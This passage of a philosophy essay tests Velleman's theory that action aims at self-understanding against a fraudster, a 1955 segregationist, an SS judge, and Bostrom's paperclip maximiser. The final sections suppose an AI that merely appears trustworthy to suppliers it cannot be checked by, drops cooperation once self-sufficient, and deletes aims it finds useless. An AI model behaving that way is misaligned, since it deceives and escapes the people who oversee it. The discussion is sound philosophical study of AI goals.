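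We would ordinarily say that Martin's love of fooling people outweighs this reason. In Velleman's theory, that love gives him reasons only because it helps to explain what he does, so the reasons on both sides are about making sense. If the reasons for lying are stronger, lying makes more sense for Martin than honesty would. By lying, he would then be serving the aim of action, unlike a chess player who sets aside the aim of checkmate to let a child win.

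A weak norm might instead be a condition on how people act on their other motives. Velleman's reply to Clark showed that he thinks of intelligibility this way. Such a condition can be strict and still leave people many choices, just as a club can require ties without telling its members which to wear. But the condition is that an action should make sense, and Martin meets it whenever he lies knowingly. Honesty can't be a further condition of the same sort, because Velleman denies that practical reason requires morality.

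The best-supported reading, at least of the claim about morality, is that practical reason tends towards morality over time. Walden quotes Velleman describing what practical reasoning would bring to our dealings "in the very long run". In *Theory*, Velleman calls practical reasoning an experimental discipline in which people keep trying clearer and more coherent ways of living.

A long-run tendency needn't give any particular person a reason to act. Over the centuries, English speakers have dropped many irregular verb forms, such as "holp" for "helped". This doesn't give anyone a reason to say "goed" tomorrow, which would only puzzle people. Clark makes a related point about Velleman's argument. He thinks it could succeed even if all our reasons rested on desires we merely happen to have. People who want to understand themselves might slowly acquire new desires that favour acting morally.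 But Martin could die before that happens, without ever having had such desires or a reason to be honest.

The tendency does have to work through individuals. If nobody ever had a reason to give up a private exception or a lie, it is hard to see how practical reasoning could make lies and exceptions rarer. So the long-run reading needs *some* people to have reasons of the kind that others can outweigh, but Martin needn't be one of them. (Velleman later gave up even this modest claim, according to Walden, because he came to think that agency varies too much between societies.)

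### Joan's complaint

Walden accepts every step of Velleman's argument for the sake of discussion, but objects that it doesn't give us what we should want from a theory of morality. He compares Velleman with contractarians, who base moral rules on what each person gains from having them. Both kinds of theory have two levels. I shouldn't use my neighbour on the subway as a footrest because subway passengers don't treat each other like that, and I have a reason to behave as passengers do because it helps me get something for myself. For Hobbes this is self-preservation, for David Gauthier it is the satisfaction of my preferences, and for Velleman it is self-understanding.

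One of Walden's objections is that the push towards morality is contingent. If human psychology or culture had evolved differently, there might have been large exceptions to the transparency and mutuality that Velleman describes. We can imagine people who never forget whom they have lied to and aren't curious about anyone else's motives. They might understand themselves very well without being honest. Velleman can accept this, since it is much the same as saying that reason supports morality only indirectly. But most of us don't think fraud would be acceptable among such people.

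Walden also objects that, on this account, other people merit moral treatment only insofar as they take part in scenarios that help me understand myself. He suspects that closed groups would often serve this purpose better than open ones. Martin's partnership with Vera is a very small closed group. Velleman expects people to stop drawing unnecessary distinctions between persons, but Martin relies on the distinction between Vera and the investors to explain why he lies to them and not to her.

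Walden's remaining objection is about whom we owe our duties to. Joan, a retired bus driver, has put £40,000 into the vineyard. When she finds out, she will complain that Martin has wronged *her*. On Velleman's account, Martin has at most missed a chance to understand himself better. His obligations are really to himself, although he may best meet them by acting as if he had obligations to Joan. Walden says this gives him at most a reason to "ape respect".

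This seems the most serious objection, because it would remain even if the push towards honesty were strong and affected everyone. Martin might pay Joan back her £40,000, but his reason might be that his double life had become too confusing and he wanted a simpler one.

### Did Velleman promise more?

A critic might say that Velleman has given up the case for basing morality on agency. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) describes a general worry about such theories. It isn't clear that a requirement to live by our nature as agents rules anything in or out. When philosophers do get interesting results from it, critics accuse them of starting with agency in general, which nobody can escape, and then switching to a special kind of agency that people could do without. One could accuse Velleman of this. All agents may aim at making sense, but the preference for honesty seems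 to come from the way sociable creatures like us pursue that aim.

The natural reply is that Velleman never claimed more than this, and never offered a proof that Martin is irrational. He says in his introduction that his view is rationalist in some respects and sceptical in others. Velleman (2013) also has little hope of explaining why we are moral by saying that accepting moral norms is part of being a person.

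But Velleman did hope to account for the objectivity of morality, as Clark points out, and the concession limits how far he can do so. If no reason for honesty applies to every agent, Martin can be rational without accepting the demand to be honest, so that demand isn't objective in the sense that Williams found in Kant. Velleman can still make the weaker claim that the aim behind our moral practices is objective.

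Walden considers the defence that this is the best anyone can do. He thinks its success depends on whether we can establish stronger claims, such as a duty to respect all persons, in some other way, and he tries to do so.

### Needing other people in order to think

Velleman holds that I want to make sense to myself and that other people are useful for this. Walden argues that I couldn't have beliefs or intentions unless other people could, in principle, interpret me as having them.

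Walden imagines a man called Nigel who wants to blow up Windsor Castle, but whose shoddy guidebook confuses it with Buckingham Palace, so all his plans are about the palace. Nigel believes he intends to blow up Windsor Castle, but believing it doesn't make it true. His intention has to be *about* the castle, and Walden thinks this depends on facts about how Nigel is connected to it, which other people could observe.

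Those facts indicate an intention only as part of an interpretation of Nigel as a whole. If he has planted bombs around the castle, we will probably conclude that he means to destroy it, but we may change our minds if we learn that he is a guerrilla artist and the bombs contain paint. Walden infers that anyone with intentions must be interpretable by someone who knew everything one could learn by observing them. He specifies such an interpreter because actual ones are often ignorant or misled.

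People could meet this condition without treating their interpreters well, so Walden needs a further argument. He turns to reflective agents, who examine their motives before acting on them. Anyone who asks what they have reason to do is already reflecting in this way, so Walden thinks the standards of reflective agency apply to them. One of these standards is to pay attention to what makes one's actions possible, which a man who plans to lift the moon with a garden trowel fails to do.

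If nobody can act without being interpretable, reflective agents must pay attention to that condition too. Walden thinks the condition is more like the rules of baseball, which give an umpire the authority to call a player out, than like a plain fact such as the weight of the moon. Interpretation is a shared practice in which other people have standing. If you tell me that joining the Foreign Legion would be senseless for someone like me, you are making a claim on me as well as reporting a fact, and I should either accept that claim or answer it.

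Walden himself then raises a difficulty. He imagines pistol-whipping a man, Felix, in a dark alley and demanding his money. Mugging is perfectly intelligible, and if Felix were confused, the mugger could explain. The mugger would apparently have given Felix everything an interpreter is owed.

Walden has two replies. Following Daniel Dennett, he says that we interpret people by reasoning as if we were in their place. Felix's general ability to reason, which Kant called humanity, is therefore what qualifies him to interpret others. Walden adds that Felix's judgements about what makes sense are bound up with his judgements about what is good, fair or wrong. He concludes that we can't respect Felix as a reasoner if we listen to his judgements about what makes sense but ignore the others, including his judgement that the mugging wrongs him.

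If this works, it answers Walden's objections to Velleman. Joan would matter because she can reason, whether or not she belongs to Martin's circle. Martin would owe respect to her and not to himself. And the duty would depend much less on how human psychology happened to turn out.

### Could Martin meet Walden's condition?

Martin is interpretable. A fully informed observer, who had seen his bank statements and heard him laughing about the investors with Vera, could easily work out what he was doing. Lying to Joan makes her interpretation of him worse without making him less interpretable.

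Martin's deception even reduces the weight of what Joan says about him. Walden accepts that interpreters have much less authority when they are badly placed to understand an agent, for example because the agent is deceiving them. He insists that a deceived interpreter keeps some standing in principle, but it is still odd that Martin can weaken Joan's claim to judge what he is doing by lying to her about it.

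Martin doesn't yet respect Joan as an interpreter, because he responds to her only strategically. If she asks why a man who owns a vineyard has such clean fingernails, he takes the question seriously, but only because he doesn't want to get caught. He would come closer to respecting her if he confessed that he took her money because he loves fooling people, and told her that he was going to keep it. She would then understand him, and he would have sincerely answered her question about what he was doing. To show that he would still fall short of respecting her, Walden has to rely on the claim that we can't respect some of a person's judgements and ignore the rest.

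That claim is open to doubt. A defendant can accept a judge's authority to sentence him without accepting her authority over how he brings up his children. She may use the same good sense on both subjects, and her views on one may influence her views on the other, but her office covers only one of them. Walden himself compares the interpreter to umpires and judges, so he needs to explain why the interpreter's authority has no such limit. He also admits that judgements about what makes sense depend less closely on moral judgements than moral judgements do on each other, and that the wrongness of a mugging doesn't make it unintelligible. Joan could well find what Martin did both monstrous and very easy to understand.

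If Walden is right about this, Joan has a better complaint than Velleman's argument gives her, because the reason is now owed to her. But Martin might still be able to keep the money. Walden says that he hasn't worked out the "cash value" of the respect we owe each other. Felix's objections must count for something in the mugger's reasoning, and not just as obstacles, but other reasons might still defeat them. Martin could likewise give weight to Joan's objection and decide that his own reasons were stronger. Whether he would be right depends on a further theory about how to balance people's claims.

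The condition does count against Martin if he gives Joan's complaint no weight. But he plans his frauds for months, examines his own motives and sometimes wonders whether to retire, so it is hard to deny that he is a reflective agent. If he can do all this without recognising Joan's authority, recognising it isn't a condition of reflective agency. Walden could say that real reflection includes taking her complaint seriously. Critics could then accuse him, as they accuse other constitutivists, of switching from a kind of agency that nobody can escape to one that Martin can do without.

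## The segregationist: when a whole community makes sense of injustice

Martin has to hide what he does because his neighbours think people should own the vineyards they sell, but someone whose neighbours all share her vice doesn't need to hide it. Hazlett's 2009 review gives the example of a committed racist who couldn't make sense of herself if she shared a drinking fountain with the people she despises.

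Suppose a segregationist named Doris lives in a small Alabama town in 1955. The courthouse has two drinking fountains, marked "White" and "Colored", and she has always used the first. One hot day, the white fountain is out of order. Thirst would explain her drinking from the other one, but she would also have to explain why thirst led her to break a rule she has kept for forty years. On Velleman's theory, she apparently has more reason to go thirsty than to drink.

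Hazlett bases the example on a claim Velleman makes about gender. As Hazlett reports it, we shouldn't give up traditional gender roles if we can't make "good, honest sense of ourselves" without them. Hazlett calls this an interesting twist, because the philosopher Charles Taylor had associated the modern ideal of being true to oneself with social progressivism, and Velleman's version looks conservative. Hazlett doesn't say whether this is a fault in the theory.

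The remark about gender is only a conditional, and we can see why someone would accept it. If a woman who has only ever prepared to be a wife and mother drops that role, she and everyone who deals with her may struggle to understand what she is doing instead. This is a reason to have a new role ready before abandoning the old one, even if the old one is unfair. Velleman also allows that people trying a new way of life may go through an "initial period of inauthentic pretense". So Doris could try the other fountain before she could honestly explain it, just as beginners in Tae Kwon Do bow before they mean it. But she would need a reason to start, and nearly everything she knows about herself counts against it.

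### What the town supplies

Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, borrows an idea from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who thought that whatever else people are doing, they are also "being ordinary". A bored person flips through an old magazine or stares into the fridge, because those are the usual ways of being bored. Even someone who robs an all-night grocery does it in the usual way. Velleman thinks we need to be ordinary because we have to interpret each other quickly, which we do by relying on a stock of familiar actions that our community provides.

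In Doris's town, that stock includes sending black visitors to the back door and calling a grown man "boy". The torturer and Martin had to work out for themselves what sort of people they were, but Doris's neighbours taught her who she is and remind her every day. The considerations that counted against Martin now support her. He had to worry that his investors would compare notes, whereas everyone in Doris's town reads the same signs over the fountains. Her white neighbour Helen is the one who has to explain herself, because she drinks from the second fountain while the whole corridor stares at her.

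Velleman describes how a dissenter like Helen might fare. In a community that admires the rich, someone says that they all admire the wrong sort of person. The others ask what is wrong with rich people and what he would prefer in a role model. Unless his answers eventually lead to attitudes that people there ordinarily have, his attempt at justification will fail. He can say that he just doesn't admire the rich, but then he has stopped trying to justify himself.

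Helen can still appeal to her neighbours' own attitudes. They go to church, dislike bullies, and would be furious if a shopkeeper made them wait outside in the rain. But she depends on their having such attitudes and being willing to apply them to black people.

Kauppinen (2015), reviewing the book's first edition under the same title, doubts that being ordinary justifies anything. Perhaps the ordinary way of arresting black people is brutal, he says, and that is what is wrong with it. He suggests that doing something well means serving the purpose of the activity. He notes that Velleman could agree, if the purpose is whatever people ordinarily want from the activity. That answer wouldn't help much in Doris's town, where white residents may well want the police to frighten black people.

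### Would the town understand itself better without the signs?

Doris makes sense of segregation partly through false beliefs. She thinks that black people carry diseases white people don't, and that the black people in her town are happy with the way things are. Velleman thinks the facts largely settle what people should converge on believing, but leave them more leeway about what to feel. If a doctor persuaded Doris that both fountains were equally clean, she would have one less explanation for avoiding the second.

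She would still have others. Her mistakes are about other people, so her beliefs about herself could all be true. She does despise black people, and her parents did teach her to keep away from them. Without the theory about disease, her contempt might puzzle her, as the shoes he didn't need puzzled the man buying them, and it might fade. But she might also start saying, truthfully, "that's how we do things here".

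A second objection is that segregation shuts some people out of the mutual understanding that Velleman values. He can't reply that black residents belong to a different community, because he uses "community" for people who live near each other and so have to interact often. Doris's cook, Ida, works in her kitchen six days a week. Ida could lose her job if she said she was unhappy, so she says she is content, and Doris believes her. Doris therefore misunderstands someone she sees nearly every day, and never hears what Ida could have told her about herself. On Velleman's theory, this should count against segregation.

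But Doris and Ida can get through most days without confusion, because each knows what a cook does and what an employer does. Velleman himself cites an ethnographer's report that the Baining of Papua New Guinea are reluctant to speculate about anyone's motives, including their own, and describe people more by their social roles. There is nothing unjust about that, but if people can make sense of each other through roles, a hierarchy in which everyone knows their role could be very intelligible, even if some people, like Ida, have no say in what their role is.

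Velleman argues that shared practices tend to be good for the people who share them. He starts from Hume's example of two people in a boat, each pulling one oar. If either slacks off, the boat goes round in circles, so they settle on a level of effort that suits them both, without discussing it. Velleman thinks ways of life develop through this sort of spontaneous coordination, which favours mutual benefit over mutual harm.

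This works best when both people obviously prefer the same outcome. Suppose instead that a white person and a black person meet on a pavement too narrow for both. The numbers show how good each result is for each person, with the white person's first.

| | Black person keeps going | Black person steps into the road |
|---|---|---|
| **White person keeps going** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **White person steps into the road** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

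If the rule is that black people step into the road, neither person can do better by breaking it alone. The black person would go from 1 to 0 by staying on the pavement, and the white person from 3 to 0 by stepping off it. Both do better than if they collided, so the rule benefits both, although the white person gets three times as much from it. If the rule were that whoever is heading north keeps going, people who walked north as often as south would each get (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 on average. That would be fairer, but both rules prevent collisions, so the need to coordinate is no reason to prefer one to the other. Doris's town also doesn't rely on spontaneous coordination. A black man who stays on the pavement risks a beating, which is much worse for him than 0.

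A third objection is that segregation needs constant special explanations. Louisiana's 1890 law separating railway passengers by race made an exception for nurses looking after children of the other race. Ida may cook Doris's dinner and hold her baby, but may not sit at her table. If the races must keep apart, each of these arrangements needs an excuse, and Velleman expects people to get rid of needless exceptions. Officials who insist the two fountains are equal will also have to explain why only one has cold water.

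However, a different rule would cover all these cases, namely that black people may come close to white people to serve them, but not as equals. If the town admitted this, it could drop its excuses. An acknowledged hierarchy therefore does better on this test than a hypocritical one.

In practice, people who openly defend a hierarchy usually do so with falsehoods. In 1861, Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that his government's cornerstone was the "great truth" that black people were not equal to white people. So the objection about false beliefs applies to him. But a ruling group could simply say that it likes its privileges and is strong enough to keep them. Its members needn't be wrong about themselves or anyone else. The rules would be clear, and nobody would have to make excuses for them.

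Such people seem able to make sense to themselves, but those below them wouldn't have to put up with the injustice. Ida could explain joining a bus boycott by her anger at least as easily as Doris could explain opposing it. Velleman's theory therefore gives Ida a reason to resist, without giving Doris a reason to give way.

### Velleman's relativism

In 2009, Velleman expected practical reason to favour ways of life with the same general features everywhere. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* defends the view that moralities are valid only locally. Velleman compares reasons to directions. "Straight ahead" is the way to Washington Square for someone walking south on Fifth Avenue, but it makes no sense to ask for the correct directions from nowhere in particular. Similarly, he thinks facts count as reasons only from the perspective of a community, with its shared ways of thinking, feeling and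 acting.

He applies this to female circumcision. The Kikuyu of Kenya may have reasons to practise it that come from their way of life, just as Westerners have reasons to abominate it that come from theirs. The Kikuyu may also have reasons to abolish it, if it violates their other mores, but outsiders can't assume that they do. By the same argument, a visitor from Chicago couldn't tell Doris that she had a reason to take down the signs unless he could find that reason in her own way of life.

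In the real Alabama the visitor probably could, because he and Doris shared a constitution, a religion and many radio programmes. In an isolated town of open supremacists, he might not be able to. Velleman acknowledges that communities have vague boundaries and that treating them as separate is an idealisation.

Walden cites a chapter of this book as evidence that Velleman has backed away even from his modest claim about morality, because agency varies too much between societies. The chapter does emphasise variation, and begins with a Sherpa man accused of murder. The court flogged him, then flogged him and his accuser together, but neither changed his story. Finally they threw dice, and the accused won two throws out of three. According to the anthropologist Robert Paul, Sherpas settle disputes this way because they care less about finding out what happened than about agreeing on a story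 that lets everyone go on living together.

Sherpas also avoid talking about people's motives, so Velleman doubts that they think of themselves in the way Kant thought all agents must. On Kant's view, agents must think of themselves as acting on a desire only if anyone could recognise it as a good enough reason. Velleman concludes that every agent is committed to making his behaviour his own doing, but that societies have different ideas of what this involves.

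But the chapter doesn't retract the earlier claim, and elsewhere in the book Velleman defends something close to it. He says that ways of life tend to be "recognizably moral, however horrifically or appallingly so", and that the foundations of his relativism are also foundations for "pro-moral values". So Walden's report goes too far. Velleman no longer thinks different societies must end up with the same morality. What a community has reason to change depends on what it is already like, so two communities could keep reforming themselves sensibly and never agree. He also relies on human nature, including our aversion to pain and need for company, to explain why moralities resemble each other.

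Velleman still holds that some ways of life are more advanced than others, in that they make it easier for people to understand themselves and one another. He says that this isn't a moral standard, and that philosophers can't apply it by reflection alone, because people have to try out ways of living and talk to those who live differently. Doris's town would probably do worse by this standard than an integrated one, given how little she knows about Ida. But as Kauppinen points out, Velleman uses the standard to judge a community's mores, while people's reasons for acting still depend on the mores of their own community. Learning that her town was less advanced wouldn't by itself give Doris a reason to drink from the other fountain.

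Kauppinen thinks this misdescribes what we mean when we call something wrong. It would be odd to say "Torture is wrong, but it's not wrong for ISIS to torture", because the second half takes back the first. He also says that if the Kikuyu have a reason not to cut girls, that reason is the girls' suffering, not how Westerners live. Ida could likewise say that the signs are wrong because of what they do to *her*. On Velleman's theory, her humiliation is a reason for Doris only if something in Doris's way of life makes it one.

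### A judge in the SS

Ida and Helen object to their town's rules. People can also oppose some of an institution's crimes while serving it. Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2015), in *Konrad Morgen*, study a judge in the courts of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, assigned Morgen to root out corruption in the camps, but Morgen went on to prosecute camp officers for murdering prisoners. According to *Konrad Morgen*, he secured the convictions of several commandants, two of whom died for their crimes. He could not prosecute anyone for the systematic extermination of the Jews.

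The title of Pauer-Studer and Velleman's German edition is a quotation, *»Weil ich nun mal ein Gerechtigkeitsfanatiker bin«*, or "because I happen to be a fanatic for justice". If this is how Morgen saw himself, he was explaining his conduct by a trait, like a man who says he arrives early because he is punctual. The SS had judges, trials and a charge of murder, which gave him a recognisable way to act on that trait, but it had no procedure for charging the state with murder.

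Wimmer's (2017) interview with Pauer-Studer is headlined *»Sein Gewissen versagte nicht gänzlich«* ("His conscience did not entirely fail"), referring to Morgen. In Velleman's terms, we might say that Morgen found reasons to resist within the order he served, as Helen did in her neighbours' religion. Reviewing the book in *A Conscience in Hell*, Fried asks a question that this leaves open, whether we really must do what the law says we must. Legal philosophers disagree over how law is related to morality, and their main test case has been Nazi law, as Pauer-Studer (2012) notes in *Law and Morality under Evil Conditions*.

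It was also very strange that Morgen prosecuted officers for murdering prisoners while the organisation he worked for was murdering millions of people. A fanatic for justice who noticed this would have had trouble explaining himself. He could have removed the difficulty by treating the extermination as murder too and refusing to serve the people responsible, but also by no longer caring about the murders he was prosecuting.

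## The paperclip maximiser: can an intelligent machine have any goal?

Doris took her idea of herself from her town, and even Martin needed investors. A machine might have no human motives and no need for other people. Nick Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. If it became powerful enough, it might turn the whole Earth, including the people who built it, into paperclips. Like the man who turns on radios, it could rank all its options by a single number and never contradict itself.

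### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom thinks we underestimate how much minds could differ. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the comedian, seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind needn't care about any of these. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build one that only wanted to count the grains of sand on Boracay than one with human values.

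Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal, which allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals. Perhaps a system has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, which takes some processing power. And a mind that could modify itself and badly wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that his thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine the goal they intended.

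One might object that a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths, and that discovering them would change what it wanted. Hume would have denied that beliefs alone can change desires. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, since the machine might have desires strong enough to override any such belief, or might never form the belief.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence deliberately leaves out richer kinds of rationality. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising toothache on Tuesday over a mild one on Monday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning and so count as intelligent under his definition.

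If Velleman's aim did exclude some goals, Bostrom could treat it in the same way. He could say that a machine with one of those goals was not fully rational, but was no less intelligent for that.

### Could such a machine exist?

Bostrom argues for his thesis only briefly, but Armstrong defends a narrower version at more length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"). He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, because a machine that needed twenty years to check what its goal was would never get anything done. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with any of the remaining goals.

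Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that collects as much reward as possible. AIXI does about as well as any agent could, whatever we choose to reward, so we could reward it for paperclips. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks us to imagine an agent of this kind designing a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. The smaller machine is possible if its design would work, whether or not the designer could exist.

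Armstrong also points out that anyone who denies his thesis must believe there is some goal for which a human society could not build a capable machine, even if it spent a million years and vast resources trying. They must also believe that the same society would fail if it tried to achieve the goal itself. Neither failure seems likely when the goal is to make paperclips.

Armstrong's argument is persuasive partly because he requires so little of an agent. He says that something has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A country that devoted its whole economy to making paperclips because a powerful enemy demanded them would pass this test, although its people would want only to survive. The argument therefore gives us good reason to think that a machine could reliably fill the world with paperclips, but it leaves open whether the machine would be an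 agent in Velleman's sense.

Some philosophers try to derive morality from agency. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being, and András Kornai, who thought Gewirth's argument a worthwhile starting point for work on machine morality. Armstrong leaves the dispute about moral realism aside because he wants to know which motives people could put into a machine.

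### Three things the thesis might mean

The claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal might mean that (1) an intelligent machine with any given goal is possible, (2) such a machine needn't be making a rational mistake, or (3) nothing would push it to change its goal. Bostrom and Armstrong defend only the first, which they call the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats a similarly modest version of the thesis as a premise in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. On this version, training a system to be very good at choosing the means to an end doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

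Parfit's man shows that one of the claims can be true while another is false. He seems possible even if he is irrational, and he might stay irrational all his life. A machine could also have a reason to change a goal even if the goal involved no mistake. Bostrom expects machines to keep their final goals in most cases, because a machine judges any change by the goal it has now. If the maximiser switched to collecting stamps, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason not to switch.

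But Bostrom lists some exceptions. Suppose the maximiser can make 5 million paperclips with the steel it has. A steelmaker will sell it more, but only if it adopts keeping its contracts as a final goal and lets the steelmaker check that it has done so. With the extra steel it could make 12 million paperclips, or 11 million if it keeps its contracts. That is still more than 5 million, so by its present standard it should give itself a second final goal.

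If the maximiser had Velleman's aim, the effect would depend on how much the aim demands. A *strong* aim would exclude some final ends, and we can assume that making paperclips for their own sake is one of them. A *weak* aim would favour some options but wouldn't exclude any final end. The machine would satisfy an *empty* aim whenever it knew which motive it was acting on.

| Aim at intelligibility | Is the maximiser possible? | Must it be making a mistake? | Does the aim push it to change? |
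|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes, unless every intelligent machine must have the aim and obey it | Yes, if it has the aim | Yes, if it has the aim |
| Weak | Yes | No, but it might be if its other motives conflict with the goal | Only if there is such a conflict |
| Empty | Yes | No | No |

So even a strong aim wouldn't refute Bostrom. People often fail to live up to their aims, and a machine might too, or its makers might leave the aim out. Velleman concedes that practical reason favours morality without guaranteeing it, which places him in the second row. If any motive that someone knowingly acts on makes the action intelligible, he is closer to the third.

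### A machine that knows what it is

Suppose the maximiser runs a factory and has an accurate self-conception. It orders steel to make paperclips, and it repairs the roof because rain would rust them. It can explain nearly everything it does by its goal, much more easily than we can explain what we do.

The maximiser might still wonder why it wants paperclips. It could find out that some engineers gave it this goal, perhaps by accident. It would then know more about the origin of its final goal than most of us know about the origin of our liking for company. A motive can still explain what we do after we learn that it has a silly history. Velleman asks agents to explain their actions by their motives, and the maximiser could do this even if it didn't know where its goal came from.

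The machine's goal would leave some small things unexplained, such as why it chose one of two suppliers offering identical steel at the same price. It might also find that it had shut down a working production line for an hour the night before, which would baffle it as much as kneeling in the road baffled Dave. Velleman's aim would then give the machine a reason to find the fault and prevent another shutdown, which would make it a better maximiser.

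A machine with mixed motives would have more to explain. Suppose the maximiser's training also left it slightly reluctant to hurt people, so that it builds around one village after demolishing a dozen others. It could explain this by its reluctance, but it would have trouble explaining why it acted on that reluctance only this time. It could become easier to understand by sparing every village or none. If paperclips are much more central to how it understands itself, the aim of being intelligible presumably favours sparing none. In a mostly kind machine with an odd weakness for paperclips, the same aim would count against making them.

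*emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a compatible conclusion in a different way. It argues that any agent pursuing a goal has to rank the steps towards it, and that something like moral reasoning emerges from this ranking. But the post accepts that the final goal can remain an axiom. It suggests that the ranking may restrict an agent with several competing goals, whereas the pure maximiser has only one.

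### A machine that needs nobody

Velleman expects people to move towards morality because they need each other to make sense of what they are doing. At first, the maximiser would need people too. It would have to buy steel and electricity, and its suppliers would want to know what it was doing. It might find honesty useful, or even make honesty one of its final goals, as in the deal with the steelmaker.

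That deal works only if the steelmaker can look inside the machine and has something the machine wants. If the steelmaker can't check, the maximiser can behave like Martin and merely appear trustworthy. If the maximiser learns to make its own steel, it has no reason to deal with the steelmaker. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once this no longer served its purpose.

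Martin also lost something by lying to people who might have helped him understand himself. The maximiser might get this help elsewhere, by reading its own records or asking a copy of itself. Bostrom imagines populations of software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they are hardly separate individuals. If they all wanted paperclips, they could be completely open with one another and have an excellent shared way of life without needing to treat us any better.

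Nobody has to give a machine our aversion to pain or our need for company, which Velleman thinks help to make human ways of life recognisably moral. So social pressure seems to influence the maximiser only while it depends on others, and mainly through its interest in paperclips.

### A machine without the aim

We have been assuming that the maximiser wants to make sense to itself. But its makers might never have given it this aim, in which case it might be one of David Enoch's "shmagents".

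Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates Enoch's objection with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing your rook may be the correct chess move, but you should leave. The rules of chess matter to you only if you have a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency, so an aim that only agents have can't give anyone a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.

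Velleman replied in 2009 that the aim is "constitutively inescapable for you as an agent", since anyone who demands reasons for acting already has it. He also asked who is posing Enoch's question. An agent would be trying to make an autonomous choice between agency and shmagency, while a shmagent could only be trying to make what Velleman calls an "autonomish shmoice", and it isn't clear what that would be.

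Silverstein thinks this is nearly right, but he denies that agency is inescapable, since we escape it every night by falling asleep. An agent can sensibly ask whether to take a nap, have a third martini or throw himself on a grenade, which are all questions about whether to go on being an agent. According to Silverstein, the constitutive aim of action settles these questions, possibly in favour of stopping. But someone who isn't an agent can't have reasons to become one, just as a sleeping person can't wake up for a reason. Hanson (2025) draws a related distinction between escaping a norm's jurisdiction and escaping its normative force. She argues that it is characteristic of constitutive norms that we can escape their jurisdiction, and that philosophers have often confused this with escaping their normative force.

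Michael Bukoski's 2017 reply concerns people who are already agents. Velleman had argued that the aim of self-understanding validates itself, meaning roughly that an agent who deliberates by it will endorse it. Bukoski denies this, using the example of a devoted utilitarian, who thinks that only happiness can justify what we do. Given her character, it makes sense for her to ignore every other kind of consideration, including whether she makes sense to herself. So by deliberating exactly as Velleman describes, she concludes that his aim is unjustified, except when it happens to make people happier.

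Bukoski thinks this is a serious problem because Velleman agrees with Bernard Williams that reasons must engage the agent's own motives. Philosophers who hold this view usually add that a motive gives someone no reasons if she is alienated from it, as an addict is when she wishes she didn't want the drug. The utilitarian is alienated from the aim of self-understanding in this way, yet all her reasons are supposed to depend on it. Silverstein can answer this, since he says the constitutive norm's authority doesn't need validation from any norm, even itself. That would save the aim's authority, but the utilitarian would still regard the aim as arbitrary.

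The maximiser fits Bukoski's argument even better than the utilitarian does. If it had Velleman's aim and knew that it cared only about paperclips, it would make sense for it to regard self-understanding as worthless unless it led to more paperclips. It might then delete the aim to save storage space, which is another of Bostrom's reasons for changing a goal. Silverstein allows that it sometimes makes most sense to stop making sense. After sleeping, we wake as agents and the norm applies to us again, but the machine might never restore the aim.

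These philosophers disagree about whether the aim of action gives anyone authoritative reasons, but settling that question wouldn't tell us what the maximiser will do. A machine without the aim may have no reason to acquire it, if Enoch is right, or no reasons for action at all, if Silverstein is. Silverstein says the same of squirrels, so a creature can lack reasons for action and still do things. On both views, the machine can go on making paperclips. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agents can have authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent, but the machine could go on making paperclips if that were true too.

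The dispute would matter more to Bostrom if a machine couldn't be very capable without the aim. Silverstein comes close to suggesting this when he says that a shmagent wouldn't be much like an agent, and compares it to Harry Frankfurt's "wanton", a creature with no identity apart from its desires. Velleman holds that the drive towards self-understanding is why we know what we are doing, choose between alternatives and commit ourselves to future actions. A machine that could do none of these things would plan poorly.

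But a chess program compares moves and follows through on its plans without wanting to understand itself. Velleman could say that the program isn't choosing in the full sense, and he may be right, but Bostrom only needs the moves to be good. The same goes for AIXI, which picks whatever action has the highest expected reward.

Velleman also describes our wish to understand ourselves as our general wish to understand the world, applied to ourselves. An intelligent machine need not have a similar wish, even though it would have to predict its surroundings and is part of them. A paperclip maximiser would want to know how many paperclips its factory was going to make, but only as a means to making paperclips, and it would stay ignorant of itself if that produced more of them. Its wish for knowledge is therefore not the second-order aim that Velleman has in mind.

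### Would it come to doubt its goal?

A machine might change its goal for reasons unrelated to Velleman's theory. Bostrom, Armstrong, Totschnig and Dung have all written about intelligence and goals in machines, but they don't discuss Velleman. Enoch, Silverstein and Bukoski do discuss him, but they write about agency in general rather than the paperclip maximiser.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, challenges what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent will never change its final goal because it judges every change by that goal. Its defenders acknowledge that people sometimes reorient their lives, as when a political campaigner decides to devote herself to her family, but answer that evolution has left us with a muddle of instincts and no truly final goal, and that engineers can build machines more neatly. Totschnig accepts that some people probably have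 no truly final goal.

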